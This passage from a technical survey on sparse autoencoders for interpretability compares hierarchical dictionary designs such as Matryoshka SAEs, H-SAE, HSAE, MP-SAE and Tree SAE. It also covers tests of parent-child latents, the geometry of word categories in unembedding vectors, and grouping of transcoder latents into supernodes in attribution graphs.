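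A different design that is also called a Matryoshka SAE nests the number of active latents. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, reconstruct each input several times from the same dictionary, using the strongest latent, the strongest two, the strongest four, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{i} \alpha_i \lVert x - \hat{x}_{k_i} \rVert^2$$

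where $\hat{x}_{k_i}$ uses the $k_i$ strongest latents and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that reconstruction. The weights can be equal or favour the sparser reconstructions. To do well when only a few latents are allowed, the strongest latents have to capture the main content of the input, and weaker ones fill in detail.

However, a latent's level here depends on the input. A "comma" latent could be among the two strongest on one token and only among the strongest 64 on another, so you can't tell from its level whether it is general or specific. By contrast, a latent in the first group of Bussmann's design stays in that group for every input.

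On CLIP, with 6,144 latents, the version that favours sparse reconstructions left 0.7% of the variance unexplained, with 83% of its latents inactive on a typical image. A TopK SAE trained with $k = 256$ left 1.1% unexplained, with 90% inactive. Zaigrajew and colleagues present this as a better balance between sparsity and reconstruction than ordinary SAEs achieve, but these two results are at different levels of sparsity. With 83% inactive, about 1,000 latents are still active, far more than in the language-model dictionaries above and too many for a person to read one by one.

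### Placing specific latents beneath a general one

In both Matryoshka designs, the interpreter still has to work out which latents are children of which. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds that relation into the dictionary. Its H-SAE has an ordinary TopK SAE at the top. Each top-level latent has its own small dictionary of 16 or 64 sublatents, which can fire only when that latent does.

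For each active top-level latent, the H-SAE projects the activation vector $x$ down to a space of four or eight dimensions, picks the one sublatent that responds most strongly there, and projects the result back:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in K} \left( z_j d_j + U_j\, S_j(V_j x) \right)$$

Here $K$ is the set of active top-level latents (32 in the experiments), and $z_j$ and $d_j$ are the activation and decoder direction of latent $j$. The matrix $V_j$ projects down, $S_j$ is the small dictionary, and $U_j$ projects back up. For example, the top-level latent represents "dog", and the sublatent adds what distinguishes a corgi from dogs in general. This division is based on a geometric account of how language models represent categories.

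The main part of the loss is

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + 0.1\,\lVert x - \hat{x}_{\text{top}} \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{x}_{\text{top}}$ leaves out all the sublatents. The second term serves the same purpose as the inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE. Without it, a top-level latent could become a mere switch for its sublatents and mean little by itself. Two smaller terms discourage overlap between top-level latents and encourage sparsity, though Muchane and colleagues found by inspection that neither seemed necessary for a sensible hierarchy.

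On layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, a latent for marriage had sublatents for divorce and engagement, and a latent for question words had sublatents for "what", "where" and "who". Absorption was lower than in an ordinary TopK SAE and rose more slowly with dictionary size. Some absorption remained. A sublatent can't fire in place of its own parent, but another top-level latent still can, as the "short" latent did for words that start with S.

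Ordinary SAEs often have separate latents for the same thing in different languages, such as an English full stop and a French one. Muchane and colleagues translated 1,000 English passages into three other languages and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of each version. English and French versions shared about 3.8 of the eight in the H-SAE and 3.1 in the ordinary SAE. The H-SAE also had more shared latents for the other five language pairs.

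The H-SAE also reconstructed activations much better, but the two SAEs weren't matched in size or sparsity. The H-SAE has 16 sublatents for each of about 16,000 top-level latents, which adds roughly 262,000 sublatents to what the ordinary SAE has. It can also have 64 latents active where the ordinary SAE has 32, though many sublatents are close to zero when they add nothing useful. It is fairer to say that the H-SAE needs little more computation than its top level alone, because only the 32 small dictionaries under active parents have to run. An ordinary SAE with 278,000 latents and an L0 of 64 might reconstruct just as well, but it would need much more computation.

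### Linking four separate dictionaries

Luo and colleagues' hierarchical SAE, which they call HSAE without a hyphen, consists of four SAEs with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents, trained together on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. Each SAE has an L0 of about 50 and reconstructs the whole activation by itself. Most latents in the three larger SAEs have a parent in the next smaller one.

Training links the levels through an extra loss. Let $c_i(x)$ be the contribution of parent $i$ to its SAE's reconstruction, meaning its activation times its decoder direction, and let $C_i$ be the set of its children. For every parent that has children, training adds

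$$\rho\,\Big\lVert c_i(x) - \sum_{j \in C_i} c_j(x) \Big\rVert^2$$

with $\rho = 0.01$. The term is zero when the children's contributions add up to the parent's. Training also replaces a random 5% of parents with the sum of their children when it computes the smaller SAE's reconstruction. (Read literally, the printed formula would replace 95%, but the text and the tuning experiments imply 5%.) The substitution makes parents and children more nearly interchangeable. What keeps the levels different is the number of latents available, because 2,048 latents with the same L0 have to cover broader ground than 16,384.

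Every 5,000 steps, training reassigns each latent to the parent with the most similar encoder direction. The 20% of latents with the weakest matches get no parent, since some may not belong in a hierarchy at all. Measuring similarity by decoder directions or by how often latents fire together gave nearly the same results.

One of the learned trees starts from a latent for references to time:

- Time in general
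  - Daily timescale
    - "today" and "tonight"
    - the word "day"
    - parts of the day, such as morning, afternoon, a.m. and p.m.
  - Longer timescale
    - adverbs
    - units such as "week"

Luo and colleagues warn that labels like these oversimplify what the latents respond to. A child latent can also be active without its parent. On average, the parent was active on 77% of the inputs that activated a child, compared with 66% when they trained the four SAEs separately and matched their latents afterwards. On a layer of Qwen3-4B, the figures were only 35% and 31%, so most child activations there occurred without the parent. Someone who sees that the "daily timescale" latent is active therefore can't assume that the general time latent is active too.

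The comparison with ordinary SAEs is better matched here than for the H-SAE, because each level is compared with an ordinary SAE of the same size and nearly the same L0. At 16,384 latents, the absorption score (higher is better) was 0.922 for HSAE and 0.844 for the ordinary SAE, so the absorbed fraction fell by half. At 2,048 latents, HSAE was slightly worse, which fits the earlier finding that small dictionaries have little absorption to remove. Reconstruction was almost the same, with HSAE explaining 71.0% of the variance and the ordinary SAE 71.2%. HSAE scored slightly lower on RAVEL, which tests whether one fact can be edited without disturbing others, at 0.654 compared with 0.661. That gap is a little larger than the noise from repeating the test, but it may not reflect a real difference because each design was trained only once.

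To find out which parts of the training mattered, Luo and colleagues predicted that a parent would be active whenever at least one child was, and counted the disagreements with its actual activity (the Hamming distance):

| Training | Hamming distance |
|---|---|
| Full HSAE | 21.3 |
| Without random substitution | 22.2 |
| Without the parent-child loss | 29.7 |
| Four separate SAEs, linked afterwards | 36.1 |

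The parent-child loss accounts for most of the improvement, and adding substitution to it helps little. Fixing the tree early in training raised the distance to 24.2, and forcing every latent to have a parent raised it to 24.0.

HSAE and H-SAE also give a child different content. In an H-SAE, the "corgi" sublatent adds only what "dog" lacks, so the two have to be read together. In HSAE, the children have to reproduce their parent's whole contribution, so "corgi" includes "dog", and each level is a complete alternative description of the same activation. As a result, an intervention that deletes "dog" in an H-SAE removes the general content and switches off the sublatents beneath it, whereas deleting "dog" at one level of HSAE doesn't change the reconstruction at another level.

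### Explaining what is left over

Matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing, allows general and specific latents to share a dictionary without assigning them to levels. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, use it as the encoder of an SAE, which they call MP-SAE. A TopK SAE chooses all its active latents at once. MP-SAE chooses one, subtracts its contribution, and chooses the next according to what remains:

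$$j_t = \arg\max_j\, d_j \cdot r_t, \qquad r_{t+1} = r_t - (d_{j_t} \cdot r_t)\, d_{j_t}$$

The remainder $r_t$ starts as the activation vector minus a constant offset. Each decoder direction $d_j$ has length 1. Training minimises the error left after the last step.

Suppose that $f_1$ is the direction for punctuation, $f_2$ is an orthogonal direction for what distinguishes commas from other punctuation, and the activation is $2f_1 + f_2$. If the dictionary contains both directions, the first step picks $f_1$ and removes $2f_1$, and the second picks $f_2$ and leaves nothing. If the dictionary instead contains $f_1$ and an absorbed direction halfway between $f_1$ and $f_2$, the first step picks the absorbed direction and leaves $0.5f_1 - 0.5f_2$, which takes further steps to explain. The separate directions therefore work better whenever the strengths of parent and child vary. If the two strengths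 were always equal, one step with the absorbed direction would leave nothing, so separate directions would have no advantage.

After each step, the remainder is at right angles to the latent just chosen, so the next latent has to explain something new. But the order of the steps doesn't give a hierarchy. The algorithm takes the largest contribution first, so a strong "comma" latent can come before a weak "punctuation" latent.

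Costa and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 20 features, including three parents with three children each. Ordinary ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed the parents. A Matryoshka SAE avoided this in some runs, but it made siblings point away from each other, and two of the four runs shown for the simplest setting failed. MP-SAE recovered every feature when siblings had a similarity of 0 or 0.3, but only some of the structure at 0.6. All the designs did poorly at 0.9. However, the other SAEs had to match the true average number of active features, while MP-SAE could keep adding latents until the remainder was small, so some of its advantage may come from weaker pressure towards sparsity.

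On four image models, including CLIP, MP-SAE explained more variance than other SAEs with equally large dictionaries and similar sparsity. The evidence on language is preliminary and comes from a four-layer model trained on children's stories. In that model, running MP-SAE for more steps than in training kept reducing its error, whereas a TopK SAE got worse when it used more latents than in training.

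The encoder is also more powerful than a single matrix multiplication. Costa and colleagues count this as an advantage because the encoder can find features that no linear readout of the activation would detect. But the model may be unable to access such features, which is why Bricken and colleagues kept their encoder weak. If only MP-SAE finds a latent, researchers therefore need to intervene on it to show that the model uses it. Costa and colleagues don't claim that MP-SAE is better in general, and they note that it may work poorly on representations without a hierarchy.

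### What remains to choose

None of these methods removes the choice of grain completely. They replace one dictionary size with a set of other decisions:

| Design | Chosen by hand | Parents | Reconstruction compared with an ordinary SAE | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE, nested sizes | Number, sizes and weights of the groups | None assigned | Slightly worse at equal size and L0 | About 50% more training time with five groups |
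| H-SAE | Two levels, sublatents per parent, dimensions per parent | One | Better, but with more latents and a higher L0 | Small |
| HSAE | Number and sizes of levels, share of latents without a parent | At most one | Almost equal at each level | Modest, compared with training four SAEs |
| MP-SAE | Dictionary size, and number of steps or acceptable error | None assigned | Better at equal size and similar L0 on image models | A new search of the dictionary for every active latent |

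Limiting each sublatent to one parent is probably the least realistic of these choices. Muchane and colleagues found a latent for the San Francisco Bay Area with a sublatent for Stanford. Stanford also belongs under universities, but an H-SAE would need a second sublatent to put it there. Bussmann and colleagues drew trees linking ordinary SAEs of different sizes and kept only each latent's closest parent to make the diagrams readable, though latents often matched several. A tree with one parent per latent can therefore reflect the method used to build it as well as the model.

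Matryoshka training has the best support so far as a way to keep general latents in a large language-model dictionary, because it greatly reduces absorption and only slightly worsens reconstruction. HSAE makes more sense when the links themselves are needed.

### Public dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs are also the easiest of these designs to obtain. The LessWrong post *a bunch of matryoshka saes* offers them for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 1B. In these SAEs, the errors of the larger dictionaries also influence the latents of the smaller ones, which reduces hedging in the inner groups, according to the post.

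Google DeepMind (2025) announced the largest release, Gemma Scope 2, in December 2025 and named Matryoshka training as one of its main techniques. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They also used the first groups of latents in these SAEs as a starting point for dictionaries that span several layers. Joining the groups from different layers produced many latents for nearly the same concept, so they skipped latents that resembled ones already chosen from an earlier layer.

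McDougall and colleagues used nested training for Gemma Scope 2, but users still have to choose a dictionary size and a sparsity. At four selected layers of each model, the residual-stream SAEs come with about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 or a million latents and a target L0 of 10, 50 or 150. All three targets are below the L0 of about 200 at which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw latents start to mix on two other small models.

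## Testing whether the levels found are real

A dictionary such as an H-SAE has levels because it is trained to have them, so finding "comma" beneath "punctuation" in one isn't evidence that the model arranges the two this way. The arrangement could come from the training objective, or from a person who read the two labels and assumed they were related. To tell these cases apart, researchers have compared when latents fire and what they contribute to the reconstruction. They have also looked for hierarchy in a model's own vectors, without using a dictionary.

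### Activation coverage

The usual test of a parent-child pair is activation coverage, the share of the child's activations on which the parent is also active:

$$\text{coverage}(p, c) = \frac{\text{number of inputs on which } p \text{ and } c \text{ are both active}}{\text{number of inputs on which } c \text{ is active}}$$

A researcher accepts two latents as parent and child if the coverage, meaning the fraction of the child's tokens on which the parent also fires, is above a threshold such as 0.9. If a "comma" latent fires on 500 tokens and a "punctuation" latent fires on 480 of those, the coverage is 0.96. Coverage in the other direction is much lower, because most punctuation marks aren't commas, so comparing the two values also shows which latent is the parent.

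However, *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat et al., 2026) reports pairs of latents that pass this test but are unrelated in meaning. In one SAE for GPT-2 Small, a latent fires mainly on references to time, such as "today", "morning" and the days of the week. Three other latents passed as its children. Two fire on particular kinds of time reference, but the third fires on words like "Republican" and "Democrat". It passed because the time latent is also weakly active on those words, and coverage counts any activation above zero.

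Their other example is a latent that fires on about 20% of all tokens. Its decoder direction is close to the direction in which the activation vectors vary most, and Cao and colleagues found no meaning in the tokens that activate it. Yet most of the interpretable latents they compared with it had perfect coverage, so by this test it was their parent. If the latents fired independently, the coverage would be about 0.2, so the high firing rate alone can't explain the perfect coverage.

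Both examples come from the design that Cao and colleagues propose, in which a child can't fire unless its assigned parent does. That rule guarantees perfect coverage for assigned pairs, whether or not their meanings are related. They also found an unrelated pair with coverage above 0.98 in a Matryoshka SAE, although all five pairs they show above that level in a TopK SAE made sense. High coverage is therefore necessary for a parent-child pair but not sufficient.

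### The reconstruction condition

Cao and colleagues add a second requirement, that the parent's decoder direction must help to reconstruct the child's concept. They train a linear probe to pick out the tokens on which the child latent fires, and treat the probe's direction $d_c^*$ as the direction of that concept. With every vector scaled to length 1, the reconstruction score is

$$S(p, c) = \min\left(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\; d_c^* \cdot d_p\right)$$

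where $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the decoder directions of child and parent. The score is high only if both point towards the child's concept. It is high for the time latent and its child for Monday, but low for the time latent and the political one. To decide whether a pair passes, they check whether parent and child are both among the five latents whose directions best match the probe.

The child's own encoder direction might seem a simpler choice than a probe. But Cao and colleagues derive that training pushes it towards

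$$e_c \approx d_c - (d_c \cdot d_p)\, d_p$$

which is at right angles to the parent's decoder direction. It would give a score near zero for good and bad pairs alike.

The reconstruction condition isn't enough by itself either. The same SAE has a latent for number prefixes, which fires on tokens such as "Mon" and "Poly". Its direction matches the Monday probe better than the time latent's direction does, so it would look like the better parent without the coverage test.

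Even together, the two conditions only test whether a pair of latents are consistent with each other. The probe is trained to predict when the child latent fires, so if that latent groups tokens that the model treats separately, the probe learns the same wrong grouping.

### A dictionary trained to pass both tests

The Tree SAE builds both conditions into training. It arranges its latents in two or four levels, and each latent has either one parent at a more general level or no parent. It guarantees coverage by setting a child's activation to zero whenever its parent is inactive. For the reconstruction condition, its loss sums the reconstruction errors after each level, much as a Matryoshka SAE sums them over its nested sizes.

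A small example shows why this helps. Suppose an input contains only the child's concept, as a vector of length 1. If the child latent reconstructs it perfectly and the parent points in an unrelated direction, an ordinary SAE has no error, so training doesn't change it. The Tree SAE has an error of 1 after the first level. If the parent and child are at right angles and the concept lies halfway between them, the error after the first level falls to 0.5, and the error after the second is still zero. The loss would be lower still if the parent matched this concept exactly, but a parent with several different children can't match all of their concepts.

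Fixing the tree in advance would leave some children stuck under parents that rarely fire. Training therefore periodically moves latents that have been inactive for 10 million tokens to parents with a large accumulated error per child.

Cao and colleagues compared Tree SAEs with TopK, Matryoshka and MP-SAEs on GPT-2 Small, mostly with about 24,000 latents. For each SAE, they sampled 100 parents and measured what share of the proposed pairs passed the top-five test. Tree SAEs did best at every sparsity level, whether the pairs came from the built-in tree or from a search based on coverage. Tree SAEs also had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs, with better reconstruction. Latents with the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, so they weren't copies of one another. MP-SAEs had the best reconstruction but more absorption than TopK SAEs, which is a reason for caution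 about using them on language models.

The Tree SAE does better on parent-child pairs partly because it is the only design trained directly for the conditions that define success. This result shows that the training works, but not that GPT-2's features form the same tree. Some assigned pairs still fail the reconstruction condition, and Tree SAEs have more inactive latents than other designs.

### Seven requirements for a whole hierarchy

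A list of good pairs can still add up to a poor hierarchy, for example if a parent's children have little to do with each other. Grandien and colleagues therefore set out seven requirements, based on older work on taxonomies as well as on SAEs. They apply to individual latents, to the structure of the hierarchy, and to how its latents fire on actual inputs:

| Applies to | Requirement | How to measure it |
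|---|---|---|
| One latent | Interpretability: it has an understandable meaning | Similarity of the images that activate it |
| Structure | Hierarchical abstractness: a child is more specific than its parent | Whether the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
| Structure | Sibling similarity: children of one parent belong together | Similarity between the children's typical images |
| Firing | Activation implication: an active child comes with an active parent | Coverage |
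| Firing | Activation dominance: the parent is usually at least as strong as the child | Share of joint activations on which it is |
| Firing | Frequent refinement: an active parent often comes with an active child | Share of the parent's activations with at least one active child |
| Firing | Conditional correlation: parent and children get stronger together | Rank correlation of their activations |

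The two structural measures have to work without human labels. Grandien and colleagues start from a coherence score for each latent $f$:

$$s_m(f) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j\, \text{sim}(e_i, e_j)}{\sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j}$$

Here $a_i$ is the latent's activation on image $i$, rescaled to the range 0 to 1, and $\text{sim}(e_i, e_j)$ is the cosine similarity between the vectors an image model gives to images $i$ and $j$. A latent for roosters should score higher than one for birds, because pictures of roosters resemble each other more. A parent-child pair satisfies hierarchical abstractness if the child has the higher score. On ImageNet, a labelled image collection with a known hierarchy, the score put 94% of the parent-child pairs in the right order, so it's a reasonable substitute for human judgement on ordinary objects.

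Two of the firing measures look at strength, which coverage ignores:

$$\text{dominance}(p, c) = P\left(a_p \ge a_c \mid \text{both are active}\right)$$

$$\text{correlation}(p) = \rho\left(a_p,\; \max_{c} a_c\right)$$

The correlation $\rho$ compares the parent with its strongest child, over inputs on which at least one child is active. Neither measure has to be perfect, because Grandien and colleagues expect these requirements to hold on average, not on every input. For example, an image model can have stronger evidence that a picture shows an egg than that the egg came from a chicken, and then "egg" will reasonably be stronger than its parent "chicken".

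Sensible structure matters most for exploring what a model represents, but steering the model by changing a parent feature and its children together also requires those features to fire consistently.

### Mostly two levels

Grandien and colleagues applied these measures to six kinds of SAE: a TopK SAE, both Matryoshka designs, H-SAE, MP-SAE and EWG-SAE, which gives separate groups of latents different sparsity penalties. They trained the SAEs on image vectors from three models: CLIP; DINOv2, which learned from images alone; and Gemma 4 E2B, a multimodal language model, for which they used activations on image patches. Each SAE had about 6,100 latents, and the evaluation kept the 64 strongest for each input.

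H-SAE has a built-in tree. For the other methods, the researchers linked a parent latent to a child wherever coverage, weighted by the child's activation, was at least 0.9. They dropped latents that fired too rarely to judge, small isolated groups of latents, and any latent with more than 5% of the dictionary as children. The last rule should remove latents like the one that fired on 20% of tokens. They built the hierarchies on one set of images and measured them on another.

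The table gives the results for CLIP, averaged over three training runs:

| SAE | Latents in the hierarchy | Parents | Latents at the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 168 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested sizes | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 0 |
| MP-SAE | none | none | none |

The TopK result is the most useful for deciding whether hierarchies are real, because nothing in that SAE's training encourages a hierarchy. About a third of its latents still formed one, in which children were usually more specific than their parents and siblings were alike. But parents were often active without any child, and the activation strengths of parent and child didn't match well.

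Nested sparsity gave by far the deepest hierarchies, but some of that depth is probably repetition. Around 1,700 latents, about half of those in the hierarchy, fired together with their closest sibling on more than half of the images that activated either one. Most of these latents are at the lower levels. The coherence score rose clearly from the first level to the second but hardly changed after that. The other Matryoshka design, with nested sizes, learned mostly general latents, and its parents and children were in roughly random order.

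H-SAE did worst on meaning. Its child features fired consistently with their parents, as the design guarantees, but the images that activated a child were only slightly more alike than random images. The abstractness score was therefore near zero, whereas random order would give 0.5. One parent represented kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to either.

This result conflicts with the sensible trees that Muchane and colleagues found using the same design on text. The difference may come from size. The H-SAE for images had 361 top-level latents with 32 active at a time, so the average one fired on 9% of images. In the text version, which had about 16,000 top-level latents, the average was 0.2%. Parents that broad may be too vague to have coherent children. The image result shows that imposing a tree doesn't guarantee a meaningful one, but it isn't strong evidence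 against H-SAEs in general.

An empty hierarchy doesn't prove that a dictionary lacks related latents. MP-SAE's step-by-step encoder, for example, makes similar latents less likely to fire together. A linking method that also compares how strongly latents fire did produce a hierarchy for MP-SAE on CLIP, but that hierarchy was ordered as poorly as H-SAE's.

The main differences between designs were similar for all three encoders. Grandien and colleagues conclude that the problems come mainly from how SAEs are trained rather than from the vectors they describe. They didn't test SAEs trained on text, where spelling and grammar might produce different hierarchies.

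### Parents that weaken as their children get stronger

In ordinary absorption, a parent latent turns off when its child fires. Grandien and colleagues also found a softer form, in which the parent stays on but gets weaker as the child gets stronger. The correlation between parents and children was positive on average in every design that produced a hierarchy, but each design had many parents with a negative correlation.

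The algebra that Chanin and colleagues used for absorption predicts this. A partly absorbed parent has the encoder direction $f_1 - \delta f_2$, where $f_1$ is the parent feature's direction and $f_2$ the child feature's. On an input that contains the parent at strength $a$ and the child at strength $b$, its activation is

$$(f_1 - \delta f_2)\cdot(a f_1 + b f_2) = a - \delta b$$

With $a = 2$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the activation falls from 1.5 to 0.5 as $b$ rises from 1 to 3, although the parent feature is equally present each time.

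Coverage can't detect soft absorption, because the parent latent never reaches zero. But soft absorption matters to anyone who uses a latent's activation to measure how strongly a property is present. A "tennis" latent might activate more weakly on a close-up of a tennis racket than on a vague sports scene. Matryoshka training reduces ordinary absorption but doesn't remove the soft form. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent parents might be more useful than a sparser one without them.

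### Hierarchies that don't match a human taxonomy

The parent latent for "pool" that joined swimming pools and billiards comes from the SAE with nested sparsity trained on CLIP. A further level of the hierarchy separates two kinds of billiards image. The grouping probably reflects the model, because CLIP was trained on captions, which use "pool" for both. It would be a mistake to label the parent "places to swim", or to assume that the grouping is based on visual resemblance. A dictionary for DINOv2 would be a good comparison, because that model was trained without captions.

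*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* uses a proof about which latents fire on which inputs to show that groups of inputs can always be ordered by the latents they share. That order describes the regions the dictionary of latents has learned and need not follow human categories. Whether a hierarchy agrees with an English dictionary therefore doesn't show whether it is true.

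Some odd groupings are errors. In the same SAE, a latent for birds in flight had children for the moon and for plants, which seem to share little except appearing in similar pictures. Another latent had children that fired on placeholder graphics. The coherence score would have flagged some of these before anyone tried to interpret the tree.

### Word categories in the model's own vectors

Every test so far starts from a dictionary. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) instead studied the model's own unembedding vectors. A language model has one of these vectors for each token in its vocabulary. To predict the next token, it takes the dot product of each one with its final activation vector and turns the results into probabilities.

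Park and colleagues ask what a vector for "animal" should do when someone adds it to the final activation. It should make animal words more likely, but it shouldn't change the odds between mammals and birds, or it would represent a mixture of concepts. Adding a vector $\ell$ changes the log-odds between tokens $y_1$ and $y_0$ by

$$\ell \cdot \left(g(y_1) - g(y_0)\right)$$

where $g(y)$ is the unembedding vector of token $y$, rescaled so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. An ideal animal vector therefore has the same dot product with every animal word. From this, Park and colleagues prove that a child's vector equals its parent's vector plus a part at right angles to it:

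$$\ell_{\text{parent}} \cdot \left(\ell_{\text{child}} - \ell_{\text{parent}}\right) = 0$$

"The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models" tested whether word categories have their own vectors in Gemma 2B. The categories came from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by relations such as "a dog is a kind of mammal". The researchers used 593 noun and 364 verb categories, each with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. For each category, they estimated a vector from 70% of the words and checked it on the other 30%. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the category's vector, the held-out words averaged close to 1 for most categories, and random words averaged close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out words also averaged close to 0. The results for Llama 3 8B were similar.

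They also calculated the effect of moving the final activation from "plant" towards "animal". The log-odds of animal words over plant words rose by 5.1 on average, while the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words changed by only −0.06. The levels therefore separated well on average, but the reptile-mammal change had a standard deviation of 1.2, so the odds between a particular reptile word and a particular mammal word often changed by a factor of about three.

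### How much orthogonality proves

The right angles attracted the most criticism. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same code on categories that shouldn't produce them. Joy and sadness came out nearly orthogonal, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories made of random objects were also nearly orthogonal, as were animal categories in a model with untrained unembedding vectors.

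Their explanation is that almost everything is orthogonal in a large space. The cosine similarity of two random vectors with $n$ dimensions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 0.02 for Gemma 2B's 2,048 dimensions. The rescaling also pushes word vectors apart. In a model with at least as many dimensions as tokens, it could make them all exactly orthogonal, and the predicted relations would then hold for any invented hierarchy. This requires the parent's vector to be the average of its words' vectors. Golechha and colleagues write it as the sum, which breaks the relation above. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that unrelated concepts tend to be nearly orthogonal in Llama 2 even without rescaling, so rescaling isn't the only cause.

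Park and colleagues predict that a child's vector contains its parent's, so the child's vector minus the parent's should be orthogonal to the parent's. A randomly chosen parent failed their test because unrelated vectors don't meet this condition, even when they are at right angles to each other. If two such vectors have equal length, the cosine between their difference and the supposed parent is about −0.7, not 0.

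The estimation method alone can make the difference between a child vector and its parent vector orthogonal to the parent. Suppose four words have orthogonal vectors of length 1. The parent is the average of all four, and the child is the average of two of them. The dot product of child and parent is 1/4, and so is that of the parent with itself, so the difference is exactly orthogonal to the parent, whatever the words mean. Park and colleagues saw this effect when they shuffled the word vectors.

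They addressed this by estimating each category from its own random 70% of words, so that the parent's words no longer included all of the child's. For simple averages of random orthogonal vectors, I expect a cosine of about −0.24 when the child has half of the parent's words. The cosine did move to around −0.2 for the shuffled vectors, but it stayed near 0 for the real ones. Dimension and shared words can't account for that difference, and the reply's experiments with nonsense categories don't include this control.

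Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer another explanation. Words that are close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. They model the average strength of this tendency as

$$f(d) = \alpha e^{-\beta d}$$

where $d$ is the number of steps between two words in the hierarchy. For a small tree of organisms, the fitted value of $\beta$ was 1.235, so each extra step cuts the strength to about 29%.

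They then prove that word vectors built from such statistics separate the broadest categories first. The first component varies only with depth, the second separates plants from animals, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. The pattern appeared in word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from co-occurrence, and in Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors. Vectors built from the formula alone also passed the orthogonality test with 70% of the words, while a version with shuffled parents didn't.

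The hierarchy in these vectors is therefore real in the sense that it reflects meaning and isn't an accident of high dimensions. But it doesn't show that the model has a special mechanism for parent and child concepts, since a table of word counts would give much the same result. The evidence also covers only the final layer. Park and colleagues leave open the geometry of the internal layers, where most SAEs operate.

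Their result helps explain why SAEs struggle with hierarchies. If the vectors for "mammal" and "bird" both contain the vector for "animal", all three point in similar directions and are hard for a dictionary to separate. The researchers suggest representing "animal" once and adding only what distinguishes each child concept, which is how an H-SAE works.

### An order of checks

For a hierarchy found in a dictionary, it makes sense to start with the cheap checks:

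1. Inspect each latent separately. This rules out trees built from latents that have no clear meaning or fire on almost everything.
2. Measure coverage on new inputs, and compare it with the parent's overall firing rate. If the parent fires on 20% of all inputs, a coverage of 0.25 means little. Repeating the count without the parent's weakest activations helps to exclude pairs like "time" and "Republican".
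3. Train a probe on the child and check that the parent's direction contributes to it. This rules out many latents that fire together for unrelated reasons.
4. Compare the strengths of parent and child when both are active. A negative correlation suggests soft absorption, in which case the link may be real but the parent's activation is a poor measure of the property.
5. Look for the same pair in dictionaries with other seeds, and in one trained without any hierarchical constraint. This helps to rule out a link that one run or one design created.
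6. Repeat the tests with shuffled parents, nonsense categories and an untrained model. If these score as well as the real hierarchy, the result comes from the method. If a person finds the shuffled pairs just as convincing, the hierarchy comes from the interpreter.

A pair that passes all six tests is probably more than an artefact of the dictionary. The model could still represent both levels but use only one of them, and checking this requires an intervention.

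## Grouping features into larger units

A dictionary can be too fine-grained for the question being asked even when every latent in it is sound. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, completes with the word "during". They looked for a latent active on all twelve, as a general "say 'during'" latent would be, but each latent covered only some of the prompts. The latents also became narrower as the dictionary grew. A smaller dictionary might have had more general latents, but it would have captured less of the model's computation. The researchers kept the large dictionary and grouped its latents by hand.

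### Attribution graphs and supernodes

The groups belong to an attribution graph, a diagram of the computation behind one output token on one prompt. To build it, Ameisen and colleagues start from the two parts of a transformer layer. Attention moves information between tokens, and a block of neurons called the MLP processes each token separately. They train a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts the MLP's output from its input instead of rebuilding an activation vector. In their cross-layer version, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. (Anthropic calls these units features, but they are latents in the sense used here.)

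For a given prompt, they freeze the attention patterns at the values from the model's real run and add an error node wherever the transcoder's prediction falls short. The direct effect of one latent on another is then linear. The edge from latent $s$ to latent $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of the paths between them. The edges into a latent add up to its input before the threshold that decides whether it fires.

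Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is to prune the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. Pruning already makes the description coarser, and we can measure how much is lost. On one acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes accounted for 87% of the input to the important nodes, compared with 70% for a graph with 55 nodes and 58% for one with 27.

What remains is still too much to read, and much of it is repetitive. Ameisen and colleagues gave a small research model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". Three latents fire on "Digital", each for the word in different cases and contexts. On this prompt, only the word's first letter matters, and all three latents feed the same later nodes, so the researchers draw them as one node, called a supernode.

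Researchers group latents that fire in similar contexts, promote similar output tokens or have similar edges, depending on the claim they want to make. Latents in a group, called a supernode, should generally promote each other and affect later nodes in the same direction. In a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, one supernode included a latent that fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on Jordan's name. Including it is defensible in a diagram of what latents do on this prompt, though it would be a strange choice in a list of what they mean.

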